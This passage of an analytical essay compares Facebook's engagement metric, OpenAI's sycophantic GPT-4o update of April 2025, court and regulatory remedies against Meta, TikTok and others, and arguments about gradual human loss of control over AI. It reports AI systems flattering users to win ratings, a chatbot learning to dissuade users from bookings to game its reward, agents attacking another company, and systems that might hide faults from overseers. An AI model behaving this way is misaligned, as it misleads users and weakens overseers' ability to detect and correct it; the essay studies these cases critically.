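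Limiting the fix to civic and health posts also made it depend on recognition software, which missed many such posts in the countries where employees most feared violence. Facebook's internal note *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* describes a planned one-month trial on 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries, with a quarter of those users as a control group. One condition removed downstream MSI from all posts. Employees favoured such measures partly because nobody had to judge individual posts. They excluded the United States and intended the measures for crises, so even a successful trial would not have led directly to a general change.

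Before the company settled on zero for the angry reaction, employees consulted the communications department about whether zero or half a point would be more "externally defendable", according to a July 2020 document quoted by Metz. Public criticism thus influenced the metric, though the company could satisfy critics on this point and still reward angry comments.

India is the most informative comparison because it involved the same company and the same metric. When MSI reduced the number of people using the app there, Facebook changed its approach within about five months. When staff reported that MSI rewarded outrage, the company took until spring 2020 to remove downstream MSI from even two categories of posts. In early 2019, its ranking team had also concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits, and recommended ranking public content differently. Facebook could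 clearly revise the metric when doing so served its business. Reducing outrage may also have been the harder technical problem, but the proposal to extend the downstream fix was ready in April 2020, and the recorded objection was that it might reduce engagement.

Lost engagement doesn't explain every refusal. TIME describes a proposal to act against pages that drew large audiences with unoriginal content. These pages accounted for nearly two-thirds of page-related misinformation but less than a fifth of page views. Employees told Zuckerberg that acting would not reduce daily logins or likes on other content, yet he appeared to discourage further research. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, give a political reason for other refusals. Facebook denies that it built changes and then withheld them because of their effect on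 one party.

James Barnes, a former Facebook employee, told the Journal that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the 2018 change might backfire. His account helps explain why Facebook made the mistake, but not why it kept the boost after tests had identified a fix.

### Facebook's reply

Facebook defended the change in a memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, shortly before Haugen appeared on American television. The company said that research on well-being had driven the change and that it had refined MSI over time, as it does with all its ranking metrics. It accepted that users had become more likely to see posts from relatives or old classmates with extreme views. But it argued that polarisation in the United States began decades before social media, that polarisation has fallen in some other countries where many people use social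 media, and that a ranking change on one platform couldn't explain the polarisation in the United States.

This is a good answer to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, and the experiments by Guess and colleagues and by Nyhan and colleagues are consistent with it. But those experiments took place in late 2020, after several of the fixes and during the emergency measures, so they didn't test the feed that Facebook's researchers had complained about in 2018. Facebook's staff had mostly made a narrower claim, that the formula rewarded angry and misleading posts. The memo gives no data against that claim. Its figure for hate speech, which was down to about 0.05% on the platform, doesn't address it, because a post can be angry, divisive or false without being hate speech.

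Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to addressing the researchers' complaint. He told the Journal that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage. On the 2021 change, he said the company had concluded that the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. Facebook's data scientists had been making a similar argument since 2018.

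Facebook has kept adjusting its ranking formulas but never abandoned ranking. When the company turns ranking off, "usage and engagement immediately drops", according to an employee's 2018 presentation quoted by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes models and signals that change frequently. The company can also remove safeguards it adopted voluntarily. In January 2025, it told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*.

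### What OpenAI added to GPT-4o's reward

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail.

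OpenAI trains its chatbots on a weighted combination of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the chatbot's memory and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

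An example with invented scores shows how adding a new signal can do this even if the primary one stays the same. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 2 points and a flattering one 1 point, while users' ratings give the honest answer 1 point and the flattering one 3. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have the rest, the honest answer wins by 1.8 to 1.4. If the primary signal has 60%, the flattering answer wins by 1.8 to 1.6.

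OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no data to support it. The explanation is plausible because it matches what Williams and colleagues found when they trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings, but outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings rather than the other changes.

### Why the tests looked good

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. It also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. The update did well on both kinds of test. But the user trial measured approval, which the update had trained the model to win, so the model could be expected to do well whether it had become more helpful or only more flattering. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although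 its researchers were already studying related problems.

The company also asked experienced staff to talk to the model, which it informally called "vibe checks". Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable figures over these vague doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. Clarke thought this kind of ambiguity could contribute to lock-in, but here it lasted only a few days, until the public used the model.

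According to VentureBeat (2025), the complaints came from users, AI experts and former technology executives, and some of OpenAI's own engineers acknowledged the problem. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, to limit the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old model back first and that Sam Altman said paying users would follow later on Tuesday.

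OpenAI then promised to let problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality problems, block a release even when user trials looked good. Previously, the safety tests that could block a release had focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers' judgment, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, having released this one without an announcement.

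OpenAI does not commit in either post to giving up users' ratings as a reward. In the first, it says it would revise how it uses feedback to heavily weight long-term satisfaction. This might discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but it could also reward a chatbot more for changing its users, as in Carroll and colleagues' model.

### When OpenAI removed GPT-4o altogether

The GPT-4o update lasted less than a week, so few people can have become attached to it. The model itself had been available in ChatGPT since May 2024. When OpenAI removed it at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, including some who had come to regard it as a companion. Within days, the company restored access for paying users. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests.

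The episode shows that users' attachment to a model can make it harder to correct. If a popular model has a harmful habit, the users most affected by it may object most when the company takes it away. In this case, objections delayed the removal of GPT-4o by about six months but did not prevent it. The protests are not evidence that people wanted the flattery of April 2025, since OpenAI had withdrawn that version months earlier. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o or preferred its writing. People who protested online may also differ from the much larger number who said nothing.

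### What slowed the correction

| | Facebook's MSI metric | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Surveys raised concerns in summer 2018, and the fix for civic and health posts came in spring 2020 | First repair three days after the release began, full withdrawal in about five |
| Who noticed | Surveyed users, company researchers, publishers and political parties | Some expert testers before release, then users and outside experts |
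| Cost of the fix | Executives feared lower engagement, but the documents give no figure for lost revenue | OpenAI reported no effect on revenue |
| Fate of the metric | Adjusted many times | Reward adjusted and new tests added |

Even with the same incentives, OpenAI would have acted faster than Facebook, because its problem was easier to detect and to reverse. Anyone could recognise GPT-4o's flattery in a single conversation, whereas Facebook's researchers had to analyse large numbers of posts to find a pattern. OpenAI also had a recent version ready to restore. By 2020, restoring Facebook's old formula would not have undone what publishers and political parties had learned in two years of writing for the new one.

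Still, both companies could change their systems and knew who had the authority to do it. After tests had identified a fix at Facebook, the main obstacle seems to have been the incentive to leave the metric alone, a conflict of interest like the one in pricing software. Public embarrassment gave OpenAI a strong incentive to act, so its quick response doesn't show that it would have given up a change that had been raising revenue for two years. Two cases can't establish how companies usually behave, particularly because these became famous through a leak and a public outcry.

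On question 1, users' ratings rewarded flattery at OpenAI, and there is good though mostly correlational evidence that Facebook's metric rewarded outrage. On questions 2 to 4, employees or users noticed both problems, and executives could fix them. OpenAI acted within days, while Facebook delayed or limited fixes that might reduce engagement. On question 5, publishers and parties adapted to Facebook's metric and some users became attached to GPT-4o, so reversal can become harder with time, but it remained possible in both cases.

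## What courts and regulators have changed

Facebook's executives had the authority to change a metric that rewarded outrage, but they delayed or limited fixes that might reduce engagement. When a company doesn't want to fix its own system, change depends on whether outsiders can force it to. Lawsuits and regulatory inquiries are good evidence of whether they can, because they leave a dated public record. The useful facts in each case are how long the remedy took after the first public evidence of a problem, and whether it changed what the system optimises or only imposed payments, warnings and age limits.

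### Two verdicts in March 2026

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google, the owner of YouTube, had been negligent towards a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven, and developed depression and body dysmorphia. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

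A US law known as Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so KGM's lawyers instead attacked the design of the apps, including infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. Zuckerberg in effect defended engagement as a proxy, asking why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. The lawyers answered that the design made the apps too hard for young people to put down. Meta appealed in July (AP, 2026). The award itself doesn't require either company to change its product.

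The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state had sued in 2023, after investigators posed as children on Meta's platforms and documented the sexual solicitations they received. Jurors found that Meta had made misleading statements and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation and about effects on children's mental health. The penalty equals about 16 hours of Meta's 2025 revenue, which AP reported as $201 billion.

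A New Mexico judge later imposed a far larger penalty, ordering Meta in October to pay $25 billion for misleading the state's residents about data privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026). That is about an eighth of Meta's annual revenue, so the company could hardly treat it as a routine expense. But the case was about what Meta had told the public, not how it ranked posts, and Meta has said it will appeal.

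Many other cases end without a verdict. A second Los Angeles trial was due to test two more teenagers' claims against Meta and Snap, but Meta settled with one of them days before the trial and with the other, K.D.B., after jury selection began. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) also reports that the first school district chosen for trial had settled with all the companies. Settlements may compensate plaintiffs sooner, but juries then examine less of the evidence.

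### What a verdict establishes

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in one woman's difficulties, not whether it was the only cause. The companies pointed to records of abuse at home and noted that her therapist had never documented social media as a factor, but jurors could accept both points and still find the companies liable. Their finding of liability doesn't settle the scientific question of whether social media harms teenagers in general.

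In August, in the second phase of the New Mexico case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid accepted an estimate that one in ten of the state's children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. The estimate attributed 21% of all mental health concerns in that age group to social media, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026).

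The estimate came from survey data, which makes it hard to interpret. Suppose half of all teenagers use social media heavily, and that 30% of heavy users and 20% of the others have a mental health problem. The overall rate is 25%. If heavy use causes the whole difference, the rate without it would be 20%, so heavy use accounts for a fifth of all cases. But if unhappy teenagers simply spend more time online, the survey would look the same and heavy use might account for none of them. Researchers can adjust for other differences between the groups, but they can't be sure they have found them all. Meta's expert criticised the estimate, and the judge found the expert's own presentation of the data incomplete.

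The randomised experiments on feeds that measured well-being found no effect, but they did not study teenagers, so they don't resolve this question. Some researchers also question whether "addiction" is the right word for heavy use. The verdicts are therefore much better evidence that the law can apply to platform design than that the design has caused a given amount of illness.

### Meta's settlement with the states

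The largest case over the design of Meta's apps began in October 2023, when dozens of states sued the company. They alleged that it had knowingly designed features, including its algorithms and infinite scroll, to promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use" by young people, according to Fortune's *A bipartisan coalition of 33 attorneys general is suing Meta* (2023). The trial opened on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing.

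Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion under the main agreement, which covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026), which is why some reports give a total of $18 billion. Meta will pay over ten years, and the guaranteed instalments come to about $1.17 billion a year, or 0.6% of its 2025 revenue.

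The product changes matter more here. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) sets out the terms.

- Time: by default, teenagers get two hours a day across Meta's apps and no access between midnight and 6am. Only a parent can loosen these limits. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours.
- Feeds: within four months, Meta must let teenagers choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow as their default. It must offer the choice soon after it identifies a new teen account and again every 90 days, without favouring either answer, although teenagers can turn the reminders off. Parents can choose this feed for their children.
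- Autoplay: teenagers can turn it off, and parents can require it to stay off.
- Likes: Meta must hide the number of likes from teenagers unless a parent allows it.

None of this changes what Meta's ranking optimises when teenagers keep the personalised feed. The time limit leaves the system's incentive in place, as does the fixed cap on reliance in Oberman's model. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes critics who point out that infinite scroll and the default algorithms remain.

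The optional feed could still reduce the influence of engagement ranking, depending on how many teenagers choose it. Most participants in the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had been using the default algorithmic feed, but regular prompts may persuade more people to switch than a setting they have to find themselves. Teenagers who switch may still see posts from accounts that the algorithm originally recommended, as happened on X.

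The digital rights group EPIC called the commitments an improvement, but said most of them match duties that a growing number of states already impose. It also said many overlap with what Meta already claims to offer through its Teen Accounts. This makes it hard to isolate the lawsuit's effect. Meta launched Teen Accounts in September 2024, almost a year after the states sued, so the threat of a trial may have produced some changes before the settlement. But Meta might have made them anyway.

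An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Overseers will therefore learn more about the gap between engagement and teenagers' welfare, but parents may not.

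### The problem of acting alone

Meta's time limits become stricter if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent ones. Teenagers would then get an hour a day on each of Meta's apps, within the existing two-hour total, and the overnight block would run from 10pm to 7am. Meta would pay about $5 billion of the settlement only if the three companies accepted comparable financial obligations as well as the time limits. Even so, Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the framework's success depended on all other platforms following Meta's lead, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

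A platform that limits teenagers' time may lose them to one that doesn't, which illustrates Clarke's point about short-term incentives. The settlement is meant to solve this by making stricter limits conditional on everyone's participation, but the states can't compel companies outside the agreement without further lawsuits or a new law.

### Whether a court can change a ranking algorithm

New Mexico asked Judge Biedscheid to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms. He refused, but he ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment. He also required Meta to silence notifications to minors at night and during school hours, hide like counts by default, and limit minors to 90 hours a month.

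He thought an order about ranking would probably violate both Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of speech, because it would change how Meta displays content. He also worried that restricting infinite scroll and autoplay on Meta's apps alone could threaten the company's viability, and said that rules for a whole industry should come from legislatures and government agencies.

His other objection, which bears directly on Christiano's scenario, was that the state's proposals for the algorithms were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". A court can check whether a teenager spent more than 90 hours on an app, but to enforce an order to stop recommending harmful posts, it needs a measure of harm that everyone can accept. Courts therefore favour remedies they can measure, for much the same reason that companies favour measurable quantities.

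The states' settlement with Meta also sets a measurable target. Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). This closely resembles the four-hour rule in English emergency departments. Meta might deal with reports much faster, send hasty replies to meet the deadline, or do both, as the hospitals did.

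A day before Judge Biedscheid's ruling, a federal judge in California took a different view of the First Amendment, deciding that recommendation algorithms are not protected expression. That decision allows the state to restrict "addictive" feeds for minors. Meta had sued on free-speech grounds to stop those restrictions (Meta, 2025). Swift expects appeals in both cases (*US social media orders on Meta, Google, TikTok augur trouble*, 2026). If the California ruling survives, legislatures will have a way to regulate the feed itself.

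In October 2025, a Dutch court gave Meta two weeks to provide "direct and easily available" access to a feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram, according to AFP's *Meta must ease access to non-profiled timeline* (2025). Users could already choose such a feed, but the apps switched them back to the profiled one whenever they closed the app. Meta would have to pay €100,000 for each further day of delay, The Record's *Dutch court rules Meta violated European law* reported. The change was modest, since the ruling applied only in the Netherlands and left the profiled feed in place, but it shows that a court can set a short deadline when a law already gives users a specific right.

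### TikTok and the European Commission

The European Commission has gone furthest in challenging the design of a feed, but has not yet forced a change. In February 2024, it began investigating TikTok under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to users' well-being. On 6 February 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke that law.

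The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. The Commission considers TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and says parents need time and skill to use its parental controls. At this stage, it wants TikTok to change its basic design, for example by phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and adapting its recommender system. These changes would go beyond Meta's settlement with the American states, which relies heavily on parents. Meta's time limits are, however, harder for teenagers to dismiss than TikTok's.

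The Commission appears not to have made a final decision on its February finding by early November. TikTok has the right to examine the Commission's files and reply, and the Commission must consult an advisory board before it decides. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026) puts TikTok's 2025 turnover at more than €30 billion, which implies a limit of about €1.8 billion.

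On 6 November, the European Commission issued a second preliminary finding rather than a final decision, this time about TikTok's "For You" feed. It objects that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the algorithm recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The Commission is thus objecting to the use of engagement to decide what vulnerable people see. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). In July, the Commission also preliminarily found against the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram.

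### Rent-setting software

The remedy in the RealPage case extended to the company's software. ProPublica, an American investigative news outlet, reported in October 2022 that the software might be helping landlords coordinate rents. The US Justice Department and several states sued in August 2024, alleging that landlords shared confidential lease data and that RealPage used it to recommend rents to competing landlords.

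The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025. The company would stop using competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, and could train its models on such data only once it was at least a year old. A monitor would check compliance. The settlement included no fine and no admission of wrongdoing.

These terms restrict the information that makes coordination possible, but the software can still be used to maximise each landlord's revenue. Restricting this information is sensible because the remedy only has to restore competition between landlords, not stop them from seeking profit. It could also help if shared information raises rents without coordination, a possibility that Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues examined. The settlement alone doesn't show whether rents will fall.

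In October 2025, New York State banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents between them. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies in any industry from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Such laws may help against a common supplier like RealPage, but they are less suited to the laboratory case in which separate algorithms learn to keep prices high without any agreement.

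### Hiring and firing software

The best-known American case about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued in February 2023, alleging that employers using Workday's screening software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs and that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this. In July 2024, the judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

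Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The agency theory could still matter a great deal because a rejected applicant can rarely tell which employer's settings were at fault. If the supplier is liable too, a court can use one lawsuit to examine a system that many employers use, and the supplier has a reason to test it.

Legislators have mainly tried to keep people involved in decisions. A California law of September 2026 concerns firing decisions that an employer leaves to AI alone. A rule against such decisions can give workers someone to appeal to, but it doesn't change the measure the software uses to judge them. Its effect also depends on how carefully the human reviewer checks each decision, and in a study by He and colleagues, code reviewers often approved changes without comment.

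The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. It classes hiring systems as high-risk and requires safeguards such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties for employers and suppliers from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay is a political choice and doesn't show that hiring software has become impossible to regulate, but it gives employers another 16 months to build their procedures around systems that don't meet the rules.

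### How long the remedies took

In the table, the delay for Meta is counted from September 2021, when The Wall Street Journal began publishing the company's internal research, including findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls. The delay for TikTok is counted from the start of the Commission's inquiry, which makes it too short if useful evidence was public earlier.

| Case | Clock starts | Latest outcome | Time elapsed | What the remedy affects |
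|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict | September 2021 | March 2026, under appeal | 4 years 6 months | Money |
| New Mexico child-safety order | September 2021 | August 2026 | 4 years 11 months | Money, notifications, like counts, hours of use |
| Meta's settlement with the states | September 2021 | August 2026 | 4 years 11 months | Money, hours of use, notifications, an optional chronological feed |
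| TikTok in the EU | February 2024 | No final decision by early November 2026 | 2 years 8 months so far | Would include the recommender system |
| RealPage and the Justice Department | October 2022 | November 2025, proposed | 3 years 1 month | Data used to recommend rents |

This record can be read as evidence that institutions still work. The states obtained court-enforced limits on some of the world's most widely used apps, and RealPage agreed to stop using the data at the centre of the case. Meta disputed the law and the evidence, but it was able to promise most of its product changes within months. This suggests that the companies still control their systems.

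The other reading is that courts and regulators act years late and leave the systems' objective in place. A 13-year-old who was using Instagram in September 2021 turned 18 at about the time Meta settled. Meta's default feed can still optimise engagement, and the one regulator that has asked TikTok to adapt its recommender system has not made a final decision.

Both readings are accurate, but remedies are slow in other fields too. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, and the states and the tobacco companies didn't reach their main settlement until 1998, so five years is quick by comparison. The delays don't show that the power to correct is declining in the way Christiano predicts. But they do matter if he is right that the later transition to AI that replaces human labour could take only one to five years, because a legal process of three to five years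 would use up most of that time.

On question 1, courts and regulators have found unlawful conduct or likely breaches in several of these systems, but a finding of liability is weaker evidence of a gap between proxy and target than a controlled study is. On questions 2 to 4, they could obtain internal records and force changes, but this usually took three to five years, and most of the changes did not alter what the systems optimise. On question 5, postponed rules and competition between platforms may make correction harder, but these cases don't show that it is getting harder over time.

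## Arguments about where the trend leads

Courts and regulators usually need three to five years to change a system. That delay is tolerable if AI stays as easy to correct as it is now, but dangerous if AI becomes harder to correct. Past cases can't show which is more likely, because they all involve systems that people could still understand and stop, so any claim about the future also needs an argument.

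### The case for extrapolation

Someone who thinks today's cases point towards the outcome Christiano described in 2019 could argue as follows.

1. Systems that optimise a proxy already do things that the people affected don't want.
2. More capable AI will optimise harder and widen the gap between proxy and target.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to give such systems more of the work that people do now.
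4. People's ability to find and correct the gaps will fall behind.

Conclusion: these systems will eventually steer society, and people won't be able to correct them.

There is good evidence for the first premise, at least for some systems, but the evidence for the second is mixed. Cheating became more common as OpenAI trained its research model, but the French job recommendations came closer to their target as the designers improved the proxy. In a comment on Christiano's essay, John Maxwell asked why developers couldn't use trial and error on the measurements and keep the ones that generalise best. Jan Kulveit, who later led the work on gradual disempowerment, also saw some reason for optimism in 2019. He commented that human values might be a combination of easily measured goals and complex models of the world, in which case proxies could represent what people care about. He added that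 this might stop being true as systems grew.

On the third premise, surveys show that delegation is growing, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect more. Firms can copy an AI system, whereas a human expert needs years of training. People may also stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes it more likely that machines will take over before they are ready. But adoption figures are little help in judging whether AI will replace human labour or make it more valuable. In a simplified model in the same paper, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. If that is right, rising wages today would be consistent with the scenario, but they wouldn't be evidence for it, since ordinary technology also raises wages.

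Current data do not test the fourth premise, that correction will fall behind. Christiano expects this because the systems will become too complex for human reasoning, while Kulveit and colleagues expect it because institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to listen to them. Nobody has observed either condition. When Facebook's researchers and OpenAI's engineers looked for the cause of a problem, they could understand much of it, and both companies still needed their staff. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules, so dependence need not lead to disempowerment. One can therefore consistently accept the first three premises and reject the conclusion.

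### Whether history counts against the scenario

A critique of Part I posted on LessWrong around the end of 2019 raised three objections, none of which its writer considered decisive. The first was that, historically, people who invent a powerful way of solving problems try it on everything, soon notice where it fails, and stop using it there. Machine learning is another such method, so on this argument people should find its limits without much harm.

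The critic's example was George Dantzig, an American mathematician who invented the simplex algorithm in the late 1940s. The algorithm efficiently finds the best combination of quantities under a set of constraints. Dantzig used it to plan his diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet.

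One reply was that Dantzig could ignore his computer's recommendations, whereas people may not learn what a machine-learning system will do until it acts in the world. Its mistakes are also subtler than the computer's recommendation of 500 gallons of vinegar. This is a good reply for AI agents, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone having to accept a recommendation first.

Donald Hobson, another commenter on Christiano's essay, nevertheless thought people would notice in time, because a system that learns by trial and error has to fail in public first. A program that controls traffic lights would have to cause several crashes that were clearly its fault before it learned to cause only crashes that looked like someone else's fault. By then, people would probably have switched it off or changed it. But the public need not see the early failures. The chatbot that Williams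 and colleagues trained on simulated users stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead, before any real person had used it.

Another reply to the historical argument was that Part I applies only once AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90%. If so, Dantzig's diet is irrelevant, but so is most of the evidence since 2019, including the evidence that seems to support the scenario.

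Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines automated narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex ones. AI, by contrast, might compete with people at nearly all mental work, including whatever they would have moved on to. If displaced workers keep finding new work at similar pay as AI improves, the case for expecting AI to follow the historical pattern will look much stronger.

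The critic's second objection was that machine learning was already in wide use, yet there was no sign of Part I. Those who replied said that AI still had very little economic effect, and that complaints about biased algorithms were early evidence of Part I, because nobody can measure fairness directly. One of them quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who claimed that social media algorithms had made users more predictable and had destroyed democracy, the EU and NATO. Russell's claim looks weaker now, because experiments on feeds have found little or no effect on political hostility. But there is much more evidence of gaps between proxies and targets than in 2019, so the critic's objection is now weak against the early steps of the scenario, though still strong against the later ones.

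The third objection was that measurability is only one of machine learning's limitations, which also included difficulty with cause and effect and with subjects that offered little data. Economists can easily measure a country's GDP, for instance, but they have at most a few hundred figures for it. The critic suspected that any of these limitations could inspire an equally alarming story. One reply was that researchers would probably overcome the other limitations, and that getting AI to do what people mean, rather than what they measure, was the problem most likely to remain unsolved. That prediction has held up fairly well. Language models learn from ordinary, unlabelled text, which has made labelled data less of a constraint, while Anthropic's research agents still did best where they could measure success quickly.

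### Whether better AI would repair the damage

Carl Shulman doubted that people could keep partial control for long. He expected them either to use fairly well-aligned AI to repair the damage or to lose almost all control. He allowed for an exception in which AI systems take over the United States and China, Japan's AI and robot army stay under human control, and both kinds of state survive.

Christiano did not reply to this argument, but he had already given part of an answer in the same exchange. He thought people would probably solve the problem, so the most likely failures were near misses, in which people had done enough to prevent the most obvious disasters for a long time. Such a near miss would be one of the intermediate states that Shulman considers unstable.

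Shulman's argument also assumes that whoever controls the better AI wants to use it for repairs. When Facebook's staff proposed extending a fix in April 2020, the obstacle was its possible effect on engagement. A more capable AI might have found more fixes without giving executives a reason to adopt them. Kulveit argued in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) that the most capable AI will probably come from large companies or governments and serve their aims. People who expect it to serve each person faithfully are assuming that individuals have already gained a great deal of power from these institutions.

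A more recent critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a case similar to Shulman's. It argues that because the risk unfolds gradually, people will understand it better as it develops and can use powerful AI to respond. It also argues that if everyone were losing power, everyone would have a very strong incentive to stop it. The weak point in this argument is its assumption that people would notice they were losing power. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the loss of control may be too subtle to detect until people have given up their authority. Neither work has data on how visible such a loss would be.

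Rohin Shah made a different argument in his comment on Christiano's essay. He took Part I to assume that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it was in 2019. He somewhat expected the problem to be solved by default, because people could use AI to improve their reasoning, an approach he noted Christiano himself had been promoting. But the essay only requires human reasoning to become weaker relative to the systems it has to oversee. If people came to reason twice as well while the systems became ten times harder to understand, overseeing them would still become harder. Christiano did not reply to Shah's comment either.

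A commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues doubted that obedient AI would make people reason better. The commenter's "Law of Conservation of Wisdom" holds that an AI that satisfies people's preferences can't supply wisdom they don't want. Someone may prefer not to question a cherished belief, and an AI that respects this preference is doing what it was told, even if the person ends up miserable. Developers could build an AI that makes people wiser, but it would have to change its users deliberately, which is another kind of loss of control. The commenter also argued, more optimistically, that a person who asks an AI what will happen and learns that it will be bad will ask what to do about it.

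The evidence so far fits both halves of this comment. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, just over half of participants chose to keep talking to the flattering chatbot. But Anthropic estimates that its AI code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind certain past incidents. AI seems more likely to improve people's judgment when they want to find their mistakes.

### Whether people would resist

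Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, and that writers such as Kulveit and colleagues model only the feedback that makes the risk worse. He concludes that a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely, and that outcomes will probably differ between countries.

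His historical examples include the Luddites (English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812) and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which protesters destroyed threshing machines. He sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to corrupt training data, and the American screenwriters' demands for rules on AI in 2023. He adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

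Jedlička also thinks people may react to AI before it becomes powerful. Customers who believe their bank is about to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. In the same way, widespread belief that transformative AI is coming could set off an upheaval that changes or stops its development. He calls this a social singularity.

The historical premise is sound, but resistance does not necessarily lead to correction. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of the Luddites and the Swing Riots were often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier technological traps may not escape this one. His argument therefore gives much more reason to doubt that the decline will be smooth than to doubt the outcome.

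Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, though Jedlička thinks only in passing. They argue that strikes lose their effectiveness when AI can replace strikers, and that a state with advanced AI might predict and shut down unrest before it has any effect. Christiano expected significant populist movements for reform, but thought they would mostly be badly directed.

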